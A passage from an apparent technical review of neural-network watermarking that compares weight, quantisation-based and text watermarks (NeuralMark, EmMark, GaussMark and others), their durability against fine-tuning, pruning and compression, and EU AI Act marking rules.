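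MPAI's overall conclusion, that the network fails before the watermark does, still holds. By the estimate above, a 39% rise in ResNet8's error is a loss of about eight accuracy points, which exceeds the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues, and the trigger set still passes at that level of error. The fine-tuning test is much weaker evidence because the networks' error hardly changed in ten passes, so the weights may hardly have moved.

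These results are consistent with the eleven-scheme study, in which the Uchida mark also survived fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. However, the 2026 results leave out two things that MPAI's procedure includes. One is distillation, or training on a marked network's answers, which removed the most marks in the earlier study. The other is the false-alarm counts.

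## Weight watermarks built to outlast fine-tuning

The Uchida watermark survived fine-tuning in both sets of tests, although its design does not account for how training changes the weights. Three newer designs account for this. The first places the watermark in combinations of weights that, under a certain condition, training cannot change. The second averages over a secret selection of weights. The third measures one direction in which training would push the weights and keeps the watermark out of that direction.

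### Which directions fine-tuning moves

Fine-tuning a layer with a million weights can be treated as moving a point with a million coordinates. The gradient is the direction in which a small step changes the training objective fastest. According to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), the gradient soon lies mostly within a small set of directions along which the objective curves most sharply, and this set changes slowly.

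*How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) found a similar but incomplete concentration in an image model after full fine-tuning. It split the change in the model's attention layers into separate directions, ordered by size, and a few directions held a large share of it. But rebuilding those layers from the largest directions alone produced a model that performed worse than the fully fine-tuned one.

The many small changes therefore matter too. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes a compression method that keeps only the sign of each weight's change and one scale per table of weights, with little loss in model performance. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes fine-tuning updates as dense, and cites findings that they disturb the main directions of the original weights. *VertMark* (2026) puts its mark in a language model's word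 embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word fragment, because fine-tuning usually changes these only slightly and the deeper layers much more.

An owner cannot know in which directions a customer's task will move the weights, but a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular movement. If the weights move a distance d in N dimensions, they typically move only d/√N along a random direction. With a million weights, that is a thousandth of the distance, however concentrated the movement is. The distance is also usually small. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) summarises research finding that successful fine-tuning stays close to the starting weights. A random projection like Uchida's already has this protection, so a design that takes account of training has to improve on it.

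### Frequencies that training leaves alone

*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain combinations of a convolutional filter's weights stay fixed in training if the layer's input has a particular form. An earlier version, *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, calls the mark a watermark, which fits better here because the developer adds a component to the network to carry it.

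If a one-dimensional filter's input has the same value everywhere, a training step changes all the filter's weights by the same amount, because each weight multiplies that value. For example, a step that adds 0.3 to weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. The differences between the weights stay the same, so the first minus the second is still 0.7.

The same is true of any weighted sum whose multipliers add up to zero. Tang and colleagues use sums from Fourier analysis, which describes a pattern as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. For three weights, one of these frequency components is:

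F = w_0 + w_1·e^(2πi/3) + w_2·e^(4πi/3)

The multipliers are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, so they add up to zero. In the example, F is about 0.55 − 0.26i both before and after the training step.

The theorem gives the change for any input. In one dimension, with an input of M positions and a filter of K weights, a training step changes the component at frequency u by:

ΔF(u) = −η Σ A(u, u′) · G(u′) · X(u′), summed over all frequencies u′

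Here η is the learning rate, X(u′) is the strength of frequency u′ in the input, and G(u′) measures how the training objective responds to that frequency in the output. The factor A depends only on the frequencies and the sizes, and its magnitude is:

|A(u, u′)| = |sin(Kπ(u − u′)/M) / sin(π(u − u′)/M)|

A constant input contains only frequency zero. The factor A(u, 0) is exactly zero for u = M/K, 2M/K, …, (K − 1)M/K, so the components at those frequencies cannot change.

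Real inputs do not meet this condition, because the activations that reach a layer form a map with edges and textures, which contain high frequencies. Tang and colleagues therefore add a side branch to the network, with a filter that removes all but the lowest frequencies before the input reaches the marked weights. The filter lets through frequencies of up to one cycle across the map, so even the filtered input is not constant.

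According to the formula, a one-cycle wave on a map 9 positions wide affects the marked component 29% to 45% as strongly as the wave that would affect it most. On a map 30 positions wide, this falls to between 11% and 13%. The protection is therefore approximate in the network as built, and weaker in deep layers, where the maps are usually small.

To find the mark, the owner compares each component with the original and counts it as matching if the cosine similarity is at least 0.995, which allows an angle of about 6 degrees. Tang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, each with 256 marked filters, and then fine-tuned each network separately on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101. Every component matched in all four cases. The mark also survived when they reordered the marked filters or multiplied their weights by 10 or 100. They did not test pruning or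 quantisation, and the proof does not cover reordering the neurons that feed the branch, which would rearrange the numbers being compared.

The larger problem is that someone can overwrite the branch. Tang and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to the branch's weights in two networks on each of four datasets.

| Version | Accuracy cost of the mark | Accuracy lost after overwriting |
|---|---|---|
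| Side branch alone | −1.4 to 1.3 points | 0 |
| Side branch with a defence against overwriting | 0.8 to 4.3 points | 20 to 47 points |

Without the defence, accuracy stayed the same to the second decimal place in all eight networks. The networks evidently hardly used the branch, so a thief could replace or delete it without losing accuracy. Weights that hardly affect the output also receive little gradient, so they would be stable whatever their frequency. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned networks included the defence. If they did not, the perfect matches are weak evidence for the theorem.

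The defence adds a dummy class and trains the network to assign every image to it when the branch's weights are disturbed. Overwriting the branch therefore lowers the network's accuracy, but the mark itself also lowers accuracy more than most of the earlier ones do. Retraining the network after overwriting the branch might restore some of the lost accuracy, but the tests did not let the thief do this.

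### NeuralMark: averages over a secret selection

Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark against their own rebuild of the Uchida mark. NeuralMark hashes the owner's random key matrix to produce a 256-bit message, then uses that message to select the weights that will carry it.

Suppose the message is 1010 and the layer has 16 weights. The owner repeats the message four times alongside the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1, which leaves eight. A second round leaves four. The image classifiers use four rounds, which keep about one weight in 16. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups, multiplies the averages by the key matrix and reads the signs, as in the Uchida scheme. A similar embedding term writes the message into the weights during training.

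A rival's key selects a different set of weights. If the two selections are effectively independent, only about 6% of the owner's weights are also in the rival's set after four rounds, so a second mark mostly changes other weights.

Linking the selection of weights to the message also prevents a forgery that hashing alone would allow. If weights could be selected freely, a forger could use a trivial key that reads each weight directly, hash that key to get a message, and then pick weights whose signs match it. With NeuralMark, the key determines both the message and the selection, so a forger can't pick weights to fit the message. Ten random forgeries matched about 49% of the bits on average, roughly the same as guessing.

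Averaging protects the mark because the embedding term changes the weights together during training, while fine-tuning changes them largely independently. The embedding term can raise the average of 100 weights by 0.01 by raising each weight by 0.01, but independent random changes of 0.01 to each weight would typically move the average by only 0.001. Yao and colleagues tested this protection by removing the averaging step from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

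| Change | Matching bits with averaging | Matching bits without averaging | Accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Same, learning rate 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Same, learning rate 0.01 | 96.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 40% of the marked layer's weights set to zero | 100% | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| 60% set to zero | 99.2% | 78.5% | 43.9% |

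The pruning rows show accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the marked network scored about 76% before pruning. Yao and colleagues set weights to zero at random, and the network became useless long before the mark became unreadable.

The original training started at the highest learning rate in the table, 0.01. Most of the fine-tuning tests used a tenth of that, 0.001. At this lower rate, all 256 bits survived 100 passes in AlexNet and ResNet-18 across four changes of task, whether the researchers trained every weight or only the marked layer and the classifier. When they trained only the marked layer and the classifier, the Uchida mark kept as few as 70% of its bits.

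Yao and colleagues measured accuracy on thirteen architectures, many more than they used for the survival tests. These were eleven image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2, and they could read every bit of the mark in all of them. On CIFAR-100, the mark's effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.69 points to a loss of 1.26, and six of the eleven classifiers changed by less than 0.4 points. Some of the networks were weak even without the mark. ViT-B/16, an image classifier based on the transformer design that language models use, reached only 39%, about half of ResNet-18's accuracy, so its result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a well-trained transformer would lose.

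The larger GPT-2 lost about one point of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human-written text, while the smaller one gained 0.2. The researchers trained both with LoRA, so the mark can come only from the small update that LoRA adds. Discarding that update would remove both the mark and the new skill. They tested the mark's survival only in AlexNet and ResNet-18, so it is unknown whether NeuralMark outlasts fine-tuning in any transformer.

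When Yao and colleagues tried to overwrite the mark with a second one at up to 1,000 times the original strength, every original bit survived. Raising the learning rate did damage the mark. At 0.01, it kept 236 of its 256 bits, more than the 226 required, and the network's accuracy was 91.6%, about two points lower than after the gentlest attack. At 0.1, the mark was gone, but accuracy had fallen to 75.2%.

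They tested no rate between 0.01 and 0.1, and one slightly above 0.01 might remove the last ten spare bits without exceeding the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues. More rounds of selection don't reliably help. At the 0.01 rate, 243 bits matched with six rounds but only 230 with eight, probably because fewer weights remained to average.

NeuralMark also selects weights by their position in a list, so if someone reordered the neurons, the owner would have to restore their original order before reading the mark. Yao and colleagues did not test this.

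### A forensic mark at right angles to one gradient

The third design comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They consider an attacker who has broken into a server and smuggles the weights out in small pieces, hidden in ordinary traffic. As one defence, they propose giving each server's copy of the weights its own 128-bit mark, which would show when and where a stolen copy was taken.

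The mark uses spread-spectrum coding, a technique from radio that spreads a weak signal thinly over a wide band. The developer expands the message to 640 coded bits and secretly picks R weights in one layer. Every coded bit then adds a small positive or negative amount to every chosen weight. The total change to weight r is:

Δw_r = γ · Σ b_k · S_kr, with γ = 6σ/√R

Here b_k is 1 or −1 depending on bit k, S_kr is a secret random sign, and σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. To read bit k, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its sign S_kr and adds the results. The bit's own contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to γR, or 6σ√R. The original weights mostly cancel, leaving noise of about σ√R. Each bit therefore starts with a signal about six times the noise, ignoring interference from the other bits.

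Before adding the mark, the developer runs 2,048 word fragments of ordinary text through the layer, measures the gradient g for the chosen weights, and removes the part of the mark that lies along it:

Δw ← Δw − (g·Δw / ‖g‖²) · g

With two weights, a mark of (3, 1) and a gradient of (1, 1), the result is (1, −1). A training step along (1, 1) adds the same amount to both weights, so it does not change their difference, which the pattern (1, −1) measures. Adding the mark also has no first-order effect on the model's errors on that text. If later fine-tuning moves the weights in similar directions, it should be less likely to undo the mark.

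There are two mathematical reasons to doubt that this step contributes much. First, a random mark is already almost at right angles to any one gradient, so with a million chosen weights the projection would remove, on average, about a millionth of the mark's squared length. Second, the owner reads the mark with the original signs, which the projection does not change, so a given movement of the weights disturbs the reading equally with or without the projection.

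One gradient also doesn't reliably predict later ones. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* found that the gradient stays within a small set of directions but appears to point randomly among them. To avoid that whole set, a developer would have to measure many gradients, preferably on the kind of data that customers use.

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked model on 1.2 million word fragments of instructions and answers, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. The signal-to-noise ratio hardly changed as the weights moved. The bit error rate (BER) stayed below 3%, and the researchers report that error correction recovered the whole message. A rate close to 3% would mean about 15 errors in the 511 bits that the code protects, but a code of this size is designed to repair only seven. The actual rate was probably lower, unless the decoder also used the known zeros that pad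 most of the message.

Spreading the mark over many weights could explain this result on its own, without any effect from the gradient step. Brown and colleagues report no comparison with a mark embedded without that step.

The fine-tuning was also short. To repair stolen weights after extreme compression, the same researchers trained a model on one billion word fragments, about 800 times as many as the fine-tuning used. They did not test whether the mark survives that compression, although their paper predicts this kind of theft, and they state that they did not test deliberate removal. Computing the mark takes a tenth of a second. They give neither R nor the marked model's performance, so the mark's effect on accuracy is unknown. With a million chosen weights, each would typically shift by 15% of σ.

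*LineageMark* (2026) provides more evidence on the light fine-tuning methods that language-model users prefer. It lets successive developers of a model each add a mark, placed in weights chosen for their stability. In OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, all four marks remained fully readable after LoRA and four other light methods. These methods are an easier test than full fine-tuning because they leave most of the original weights unchanged, and some only add trainable inputs.

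### Proof, measurement and assumption

| Design | Proved | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency components | No change under gradient descent when the input is constant | Full survival in four fine-tuning runs | The thief keeps the side branch |
| NeuralMark | A forged key has less than a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing | Survival of fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting in two image classifiers | The weights stay in their original order |
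| Gradient-orthogonal mark | No first-order effect on errors for one batch of text | A BER below 3% after brief fine-tuning | One gradient represents later training |

NeuralMark has the best evidence of durability, although its only proof concerns forgery. Yao and colleagues compared it with older weight watermarks on the same networks, and removed the averaging step to see whether it mattered. Neither of the other designs has such a comparison. Putting an ordinary random projection in the same layer through the same fine-tuning would show whether carefully chosen directions improve on random ones.

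## Watermarks in quantised and compressed models

NeuralMark and similar weight marks shift many weights by tiny amounts, which is impossible once a model stores its weights as small integers. Developers often ship language models in this form to phones and other devices. They can add the mark before quantising and rely on it to survive the rounding, or write it directly into the integers.

### One weight at 8 and at 4 bits

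A common way to quantise a group of weights to N bits is to divide each weight w by a step size Δ and round to the nearest integer q:

q = round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

To use the model, the software multiplies each integer by the step. Suppose the largest weight in the group is 1.27 and another is 0.30.

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.181 |
| Stored integer | 30 | 2 |
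| Value it stands for | 0.30 | 0.363 |
| Integer after adding 0.003 and rounding | 30 | 2 |
| Smallest possible increase | to 0.31 (3%) | to 0.544 (50%) |

The same addition of 0.003 can change the quantised weights if the developer makes it before quantising. Full-precision weights lie anywhere between two steps, so adding 0.003 to all of them pushes about three in ten across a rounding boundary at 8 bits, and about one in sixty at 4 bits. Each weight that crosses moves by a whole step, so the average shift across the layer is still about 0.003. This fits the earlier estimate that the Uchida mark survives 4-bit rounding. Weights that are already integers sit exactly on a step, so adding less than half a step changes none of them after rounding.

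SpecMark, an older watermarking method, adds a faint signal to the high-frequency components of a model's weights. When Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) applied it to quantised language models in *EmMark*, they could not read back any of the watermark's bits.

### EmMark: adding or subtracting one

EmMark changes selected integers by exactly one step, up for one value of a bit and down for the other. To choose the integers, the owner gives each a score, where lower is better:

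S = 0.5 · 1/|q| + 0.5 · max(A) / (A_i − min(A))

A_i is the size of the activations that reach the weight in the full-precision model, and max(A) and min(A) are the largest and smallest such values in the layer. The first half of the score favours large integers, because one step changes them proportionally less. The second half favours weights that handle large activations. These weights matter most to the model's output, so an attacker who disturbs them should also damage the model. The owner skips integers that are already at the highest or lowest value.

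For example, suppose the activations in a layer range from 0 to 10. An integer weight of 5 that receives activations of 8 scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.725, while an integer weight of 1 that receives activations of 2 scores 3.0. The first is the better place for a watermark bit because it has the lower score. The owner shortlists 50 or 60 integers for each bit and picks among them with a secret random seed.

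To read the mark, the owner recomputes the positions and subtracts the original integers from those in the suspect model. This requires the seed, the original quantised model and the activations of the full-precision model. An unmarked copy of the same quantised model gives differences of zero, so it matches 0% of the bits instead of the usual 50%.

Zhang and Koushanfar watermarked nine language models with 125 million to 70 billion weights, embedding 300 bits per layer in the 8-bit versions and 40 in the 4-bit versions, and recovered every bit. They measured perplexity and accuracy on language tests at both precisions. Of the 36 results, 19 improved slightly, 17 stayed the same and none got worse. Any loss of accuracy is evidently tiny, but random variation would rarely produce so many improvements and no declines, so the choice of settings may have made the results look better than they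 should.

The choice of positions matters most in models quantised to 4 bits. Putting the same number of watermark bits in random positions raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B from 14.61 to 27.88, but hardly changed that of the three LLaMA-2 models.

The survival tests used OPT-2.7B quantised to 4 bits. More than 99% of the watermark bits survived when the researchers changed up to 500 randomly chosen integer weights in each layer. This was almost inevitable, because an average layer has about 14 million weights, so 500 random edits have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of changing any given marked weight. A better test chose the weights to edit with EmMark's own scoring method, but with a different seed, different scoring coefficients and activations from the quantised model. After 300 such edits per layer, over 95% of the bits were still correct.

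Zhang and Koushanfar report that 300 random edits per layer ruined the model, raising its perplexity above 100. This is surprising, since those edits change only one weight in 47,000, while 4-bit rounding moves nearly every weight by up to half a step. One possible cause is overflow, in which adding 1 to the largest integer turns it into the smallest. An attacker could avoid overflow and might then be able to change many more weights.

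### Fine-tuning a quantised model

Zhang and Koushanfar did not test fine-tuning. They argue that it cannot remove the watermark because people fine-tune quantised models with QLoRA, which leaves the integer weights unchanged and trains a small LoRA update alongside them.

Newer work weakens this argument. *QuZO* (2025) describes a way to train 8-bit and 4-bit weights directly, which changes the integers that carry an EmMark message. The method in *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the step sizes, so the message would remain readable.

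*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such training on a different mark, which puts an average of 20 bits in the activations of each layer. After fine-tuning all the integers of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the share of matching bits fell from 100% to 85%. An unmarked version matched 68%, so fine-tuning removed about half of the marked model's lead. The unmarked figure is above 50% probably because the developer trains the secret matrix along with the model, which lets the matrix fit part of the message by itself.

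A user can also convert the integers back to full precision, fine-tune the model and quantise it again. In the example above, an 8-bit integer changes once its weight moves by 0.005, but a 4-bit integer can change only after its weight moves by 0.09. Gentle fine-tuning should therefore damage an EmMark message more at 8 bits than at 4, although Zhang and Koushanfar did not test this.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two stages at which a developer can add a watermark, using a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights.

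| When the developer adds the mark | Perplexity | Matching bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantising | 10.26 | 97% |
| After quantising | 10.84 | 100% |
| Both | 9.91 | 100% |

Integers have no gradients to guide training, so the developer has to try random changes and see which help. This takes larger changes and does more harm. Marking the model first leaves less to correct afterwards. The paper labels these results as 4-bit, but the label may be wrong, because 9.91 is much closer to its main figure for the marked 8-bit model (9.92) than for the 4-bit one (10.92).

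Another option is to simulate the rounding during training. *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) describes this for a network that compresses images on a reconfigurable chip. The embedding term acts on the weights after simulated 8-bit rounding, so training fits the mark to the rounded weights.

### A mark that disappears on rounding

Two full-precision models can behave differently yet become identical when quantised, because rounding discards small differences between their weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used this in *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* to train a full-precision language model that answered every prompt by stating that it was watermarked, while its 8-bit version kept working normally.

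The method keeps each weight within 0.4 steps of its integer and holds the step size fixed. With a step of 0.01, a weight stored as 30 can lie anywhere from 0.296 to 0.304. The developer can then publish the full-precision file, which people can only use properly at 8 bits. Nobody can recover the clean full-precision model from the integers, because rounding has removed the detail.

The full-precision GPT-Neo model (2.7 billion weights) gave the marked reply to every test prompt, and the 8-bit model's answers did not change. In LLaMA (7 billion weights), the marked reply appeared for 81% of prompts. The researchers could also make the reply depend on a secret phrase, or have only the 8-bit model give it.

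Fine-tuning largely removed the mark in the paper's own test, although the introduction predicts that it will have difficulty doing so. After further training on the texts used for embedding, the marked reply appeared for none of the prompts in the version without triggers and for 8% of the triggers in the version with them. After training on different texts, the figures were 2% and 15%. The embedding had moved each weight by less than half a step, and ordinary training can easily change weights by that much. Li and colleagues call this the method's major limitation. The mark is also poor evidence of origin, since anyone can remove it by quantising the model as the developer intended.

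### How a mark fades as compression gets harsher

Wang (2026) measured how well a watermark survived several levels of compression in a flow-matching image generator in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*. A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which sets the direction and size of the next change to the image.

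Wang trained the network to add a faint secret pattern, multiplied by sin(2πt), to its velocity output, where t runs from 0 to 1 as the image forms. The sine is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so the additions mostly cancel out in the finished image. To read the message, the owner queries the velocity at up to several thousand points, multiplies the results by the same sine and averages them. The owner does not need the weights, but the service must return velocities as well as images.

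The table shows how often Wang recovered a complete five-bit message from networks trained on CIFAR-10. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The ratio is a network's FID divided by that of the unmarked network.

| Change | Only the marked weights compressed: recovery | FID ratio | Whole network compressed: recovery | FID ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
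| 8-bit weights | 100% | 1.01 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 4-bit weights | 100% | 1.07 | 100% | 1.16 |
| 2-bit weights | 68% | 2.85 | 0% | 3.74 |
| 25% pruned | 100% | 1.02 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 50% pruned | 77% | 1.34 | 10% | 1.83 |

For the first pair of results, Wang embedded the watermark with LoRA and a few selected layers, and compressed only those weights. For the second pair, Wang spread the watermark across the whole network. The 68% and 77% are averages over five messages, and results varied widely between messages (standard deviations of 41 and 29 percentage points). A random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of matching a five-bit message.

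Wang compressed the whole network and recovered every 32-bit message at 4-bit quantisation and at 25% pruning, but none at 2-bit quantisation or at 50% pruning. Marking the whole network with a 32-bit message raised FID by less than 1%.

### Why a compressed model usually keeps its mark

As with the Uchida mark, rounding errors largely cancel out when the owner reads any mark spread over many weights. They also largely cancel in a layer's output, which is a similar sum. Errors large enough to flip the mark's bits usually also spoil the model's outputs. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on watermarked data, where 4-bit quantisation hardly affected performance or detection.

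This rule requires the model's responses to stay almost the same, which good performance alone does not guarantee. When Wang fine-tuned marked networks on clean images for 1,000 updates, FID improved slightly. Recovery of the five-bit message was 96% when fine-tuning changed only the marked weights, but 6% when it changed the whole network. The fine-tuned network had learned different velocities that produced equally good images.

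In Yao and colleagues' tests, freezing the other layers weakened a Uchida watermark but protected Wang's, because a change in any layer can disturb the output that carries Wang's watermark. Wang's watermark also survived better when it was spread over all the weights from the start, with 77% recovery after the whole network was fine-tuned.

A mark stored in the weights can be damaged even when the network's outputs stay the same. Wang reordered a network's channels without changing its outputs and could still read all of the velocity mark, but only 55% of the bits of a Uchida mark in the same kind of network. After fine-tuning, however, the Uchida mark kept all 32 bits, while the velocity mark kept about 73% of its bits.

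Distillation also preserves the velocity mark if the new network learns to match the marked network's velocities. Three networks trained this way from random weights all gave the full 32-bit message. Networks trained only on finished images rarely did.

### Networks for microcontrollers

Very small networks have less room for a mark. In *Robust Watermarking of Tiny Neural Networks by Fine-Tuning and Post-Training Approaches* (2025), Adorante, Carra and colleagues marked two networks that fit on a microcontroller, a low-power chip found in sensors. ResNet8 has about 79,000 weights and classifies CIFAR-10 images, and MobileNetV1 has about 222,000 and detects whether a picture contains a person. They tested TATTOOED, a spread-spectrum mark with error correction that the owner adds to finished weights, and both versions of DeepSigns.

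| Mark | Accuracy cost, ResNet8 | Accuracy cost, MobileNetV1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSigns, 20 triggers | 4.0 points | 3.9 points |
| DeepSigns, hidden layer | 0.85 points | 5.5 points |
| TATTOOED | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

These losses in accuracy are large. By comparison, TATTOOED lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points in a network with 133 million weights. In ResNet8, only 87.5% of the bits in the DeepSigns hidden-layer mark and 78% of those in the TATTOOED mark were correct at the start. Some of the loss in accuracy probably comes from the brief training that adds the DeepSigns marks. Ten more passes of ordinary training raised the accuracy of MobileNetV1 with the hidden-layer mark from 77.0% to 79.5%, and every bit was still correct.

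In MobileNetV1, both white-box watermarks remained fully readable after quantisation to 4 bits and after pruning of half the weights. The watermark based on 20 trigger inputs failed while the network was still useful.

| Change to MobileNetV1 | Accuracy | Triggers given the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 76.4% | 60% |
| 20% pruned | 77.7% | 65% |

The threshold is 75%. With only two possible answers, an unmarked network would match at least 12 of 20 triggers about a quarter of the time, so the 4-bit result is very weak evidence. Adorante and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark fails under pruning but not that it fails at 4 bits, even though the accuracy loss there is within the four points they consider tolerable.

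Triggers can fail first because the network has memorised them as exceptions, and a small network may retain exceptions less reliably than the general patterns it uses for ordinary images. Accuracy tests do not detect this loss because they contain only ordinary images. Doubling the number of triggers to 40 helped, and the network still gave 95% of the chosen answers after 20% pruning. At 4 bits it gave 72.5%, just below the threshold, but by then accuracy had fallen by six points.

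*Optimized FreeMark Post-Training White-Box Watermarking of Tiny Neural Networks* (Facchinetti, 2025) adapts a non-invasive method for tiny networks and reports that it withstands common modifications. If the method leaves the weights unchanged, it is closer to a fingerprint than to an embedded watermark.

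## Text watermarks stored in open language models

A text watermark appears in a language model's ordinary output, so an owner can look for it in any long enough passage without secret prompts or access to the weights. Developers usually add these watermarks outside the weights, which works for a company that serves a model but not for one that publishes it.

A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step, the weights produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, 32,000 in the case of Meta's Llama 2. A separate program, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A company that serves a model runs both the model and the sampler, so it can build a watermark into the sampler that customers cannot switch off. Someone who downloads the weights supplies their own sampler and can leave the watermark out. Their text will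 then carry a watermark only if the weights themselves produce altered scores.

Reordering the network's neurons, which defeats many white-box marks, does not affect a text mark.

### What EU rules ask of open-model providers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect them as artificial. The requirement applies to systems, such as chatbots, and not to model files. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

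Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), systems with free and open-source licences have the same duties as any others, according to a summary by the law firm William Fry. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that a general-purpose model on its own falls outside Article 50, though the guidelines encourage its provider to build in marking. A company that only publishes weights therefore has no duty under this article to mark them, but one that builds a chatbot on those weights must mark what the chatbot writes.

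The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. Signatories commit to putting an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so under the code the watermark can be the only layer of marking.

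The code only "encourages" model providers to add watermarks at the model level, and it defines "encourages" as indicating an optional measure. It describes "model watermarking" as a mark introduced while the model generates content. A removable sampler could add such a mark, so even this advice does not clearly call for one in the weights. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the first draft went further and suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training.

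A company that wants to comply with the rules can add a watermark in its own sampler, whichever model it uses. The rules do not cover text that people generate privately with downloaded weights, and only a watermark stored in the weights could mark that text.

### Red and green tokens

Most attempts to put a text watermark in a model's weights start from the red-green scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023 for samplers. Before drawing each token, the sampler combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to label part of the vocabulary, typically a quarter, "green" and the rest "red". It then adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token.

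A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so a bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 0.25, the bonus raises it to:

0.25 × 7.4 / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) = 0.71

The bonus affects the choice of token much less when the model is nearly certain of the next one. If one red token has a probability of 0.99, the bonus raises the combined probability of the green tokens only from 0.01 to 0.07. Arithmetic and set phrases therefore carry a weaker watermark than free prose.

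To check a passage of T tokens, the owner regenerates the green lists with the key, counts the green tokens G and computes:

z = (G − 0.25T) / √(T × 0.25 × 0.75)

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A passage with 80 green tokens has a z-score of 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance.

### Training the preference into the weights

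Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can learn this preference through distillation. The teacher is the original model with the red-green bonus added to its scores. The student starts as a copy of the original and trains to produce the teacher's probabilities without the bonus. The training objective adds up the difference between the two at every position t of the training texts:

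L = Σ KL(teacher's probabilities at t ‖ student's probabilities at t)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and q, it equals Σ p_i·log(p_i/q_i), which is zero only when they are identical. If the teacher gives the green tokens a total probability of 0.71 and the student gives them 0.25, the divergence between these totals is 0.47. It falls to 0.03 when the student gives them 0.60. Training needs no separate embedding term, because the teacher's probabilities carry both the ordinary predictions and the mark.

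After training, the student produces watermarked text with any standard sampler, and the owner detects it with the same z-score as before. However, the green list depends on the previous token, so a Llama 2 student has to learn a different list for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

### GaussMark: a random shift and a gradient test

GaussMark, which Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin published in 2025, needs no training. The owner adds a random number to each weight in one of the model's weight matrices, drawing each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. These random numbers, ε, are the key.

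To test a text, the owner computes its log-probability under the unmarked model and finds the gradient g with respect to the chosen weights. The gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make the text more likely. A model with its weights shifted by ε tends to write text that the shift makes more likely, so g should point slightly in the direction of ε. The test statistic measures this:

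Z = ε·g / (σ‖g‖)

Suppose a model has only two weights, σ is 0.01, the key is (0.02, −0.01) and the gradient for a text is (3, −1). Then ε·g is 0.07, ‖g‖ is about 3.16, and Z is 0.07/(0.01 × 3.16), or about 2.2.

For a text written without the marked model, the gradient is independent of the key, and Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives an FPR of 5%, and 2.326 gives 1%. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) prove in *MarkTune* that this holds for any text independent of the key. The owner of a red-green mark can use a similar calculation, but repeated phrases can distort the count.

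GaussMark's detector is slower because it has to run a forward pass and part of a backward pass through the unmarked model for the text. The owner must also keep that model private, because anyone who had both versions could subtract one set of weights from the other and recover the key.

### Durability on Llama 2 7B

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested these marks against changes that users of open models commonly make. They marked the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, altered it, and had it write 200-token continuations of 100 news articles. The table gives the TPR at 5% FPR and the median perplexity of the continuations.

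| Change to the marked model | Distilled red-green: TPR | Perplexity | GaussMark: TPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 6.6 | 99% | 7.5 |
| 4-bit weights (three methods) | 98–99% | 6.6–7.0 | 95–97% | 8.0–8.4 |
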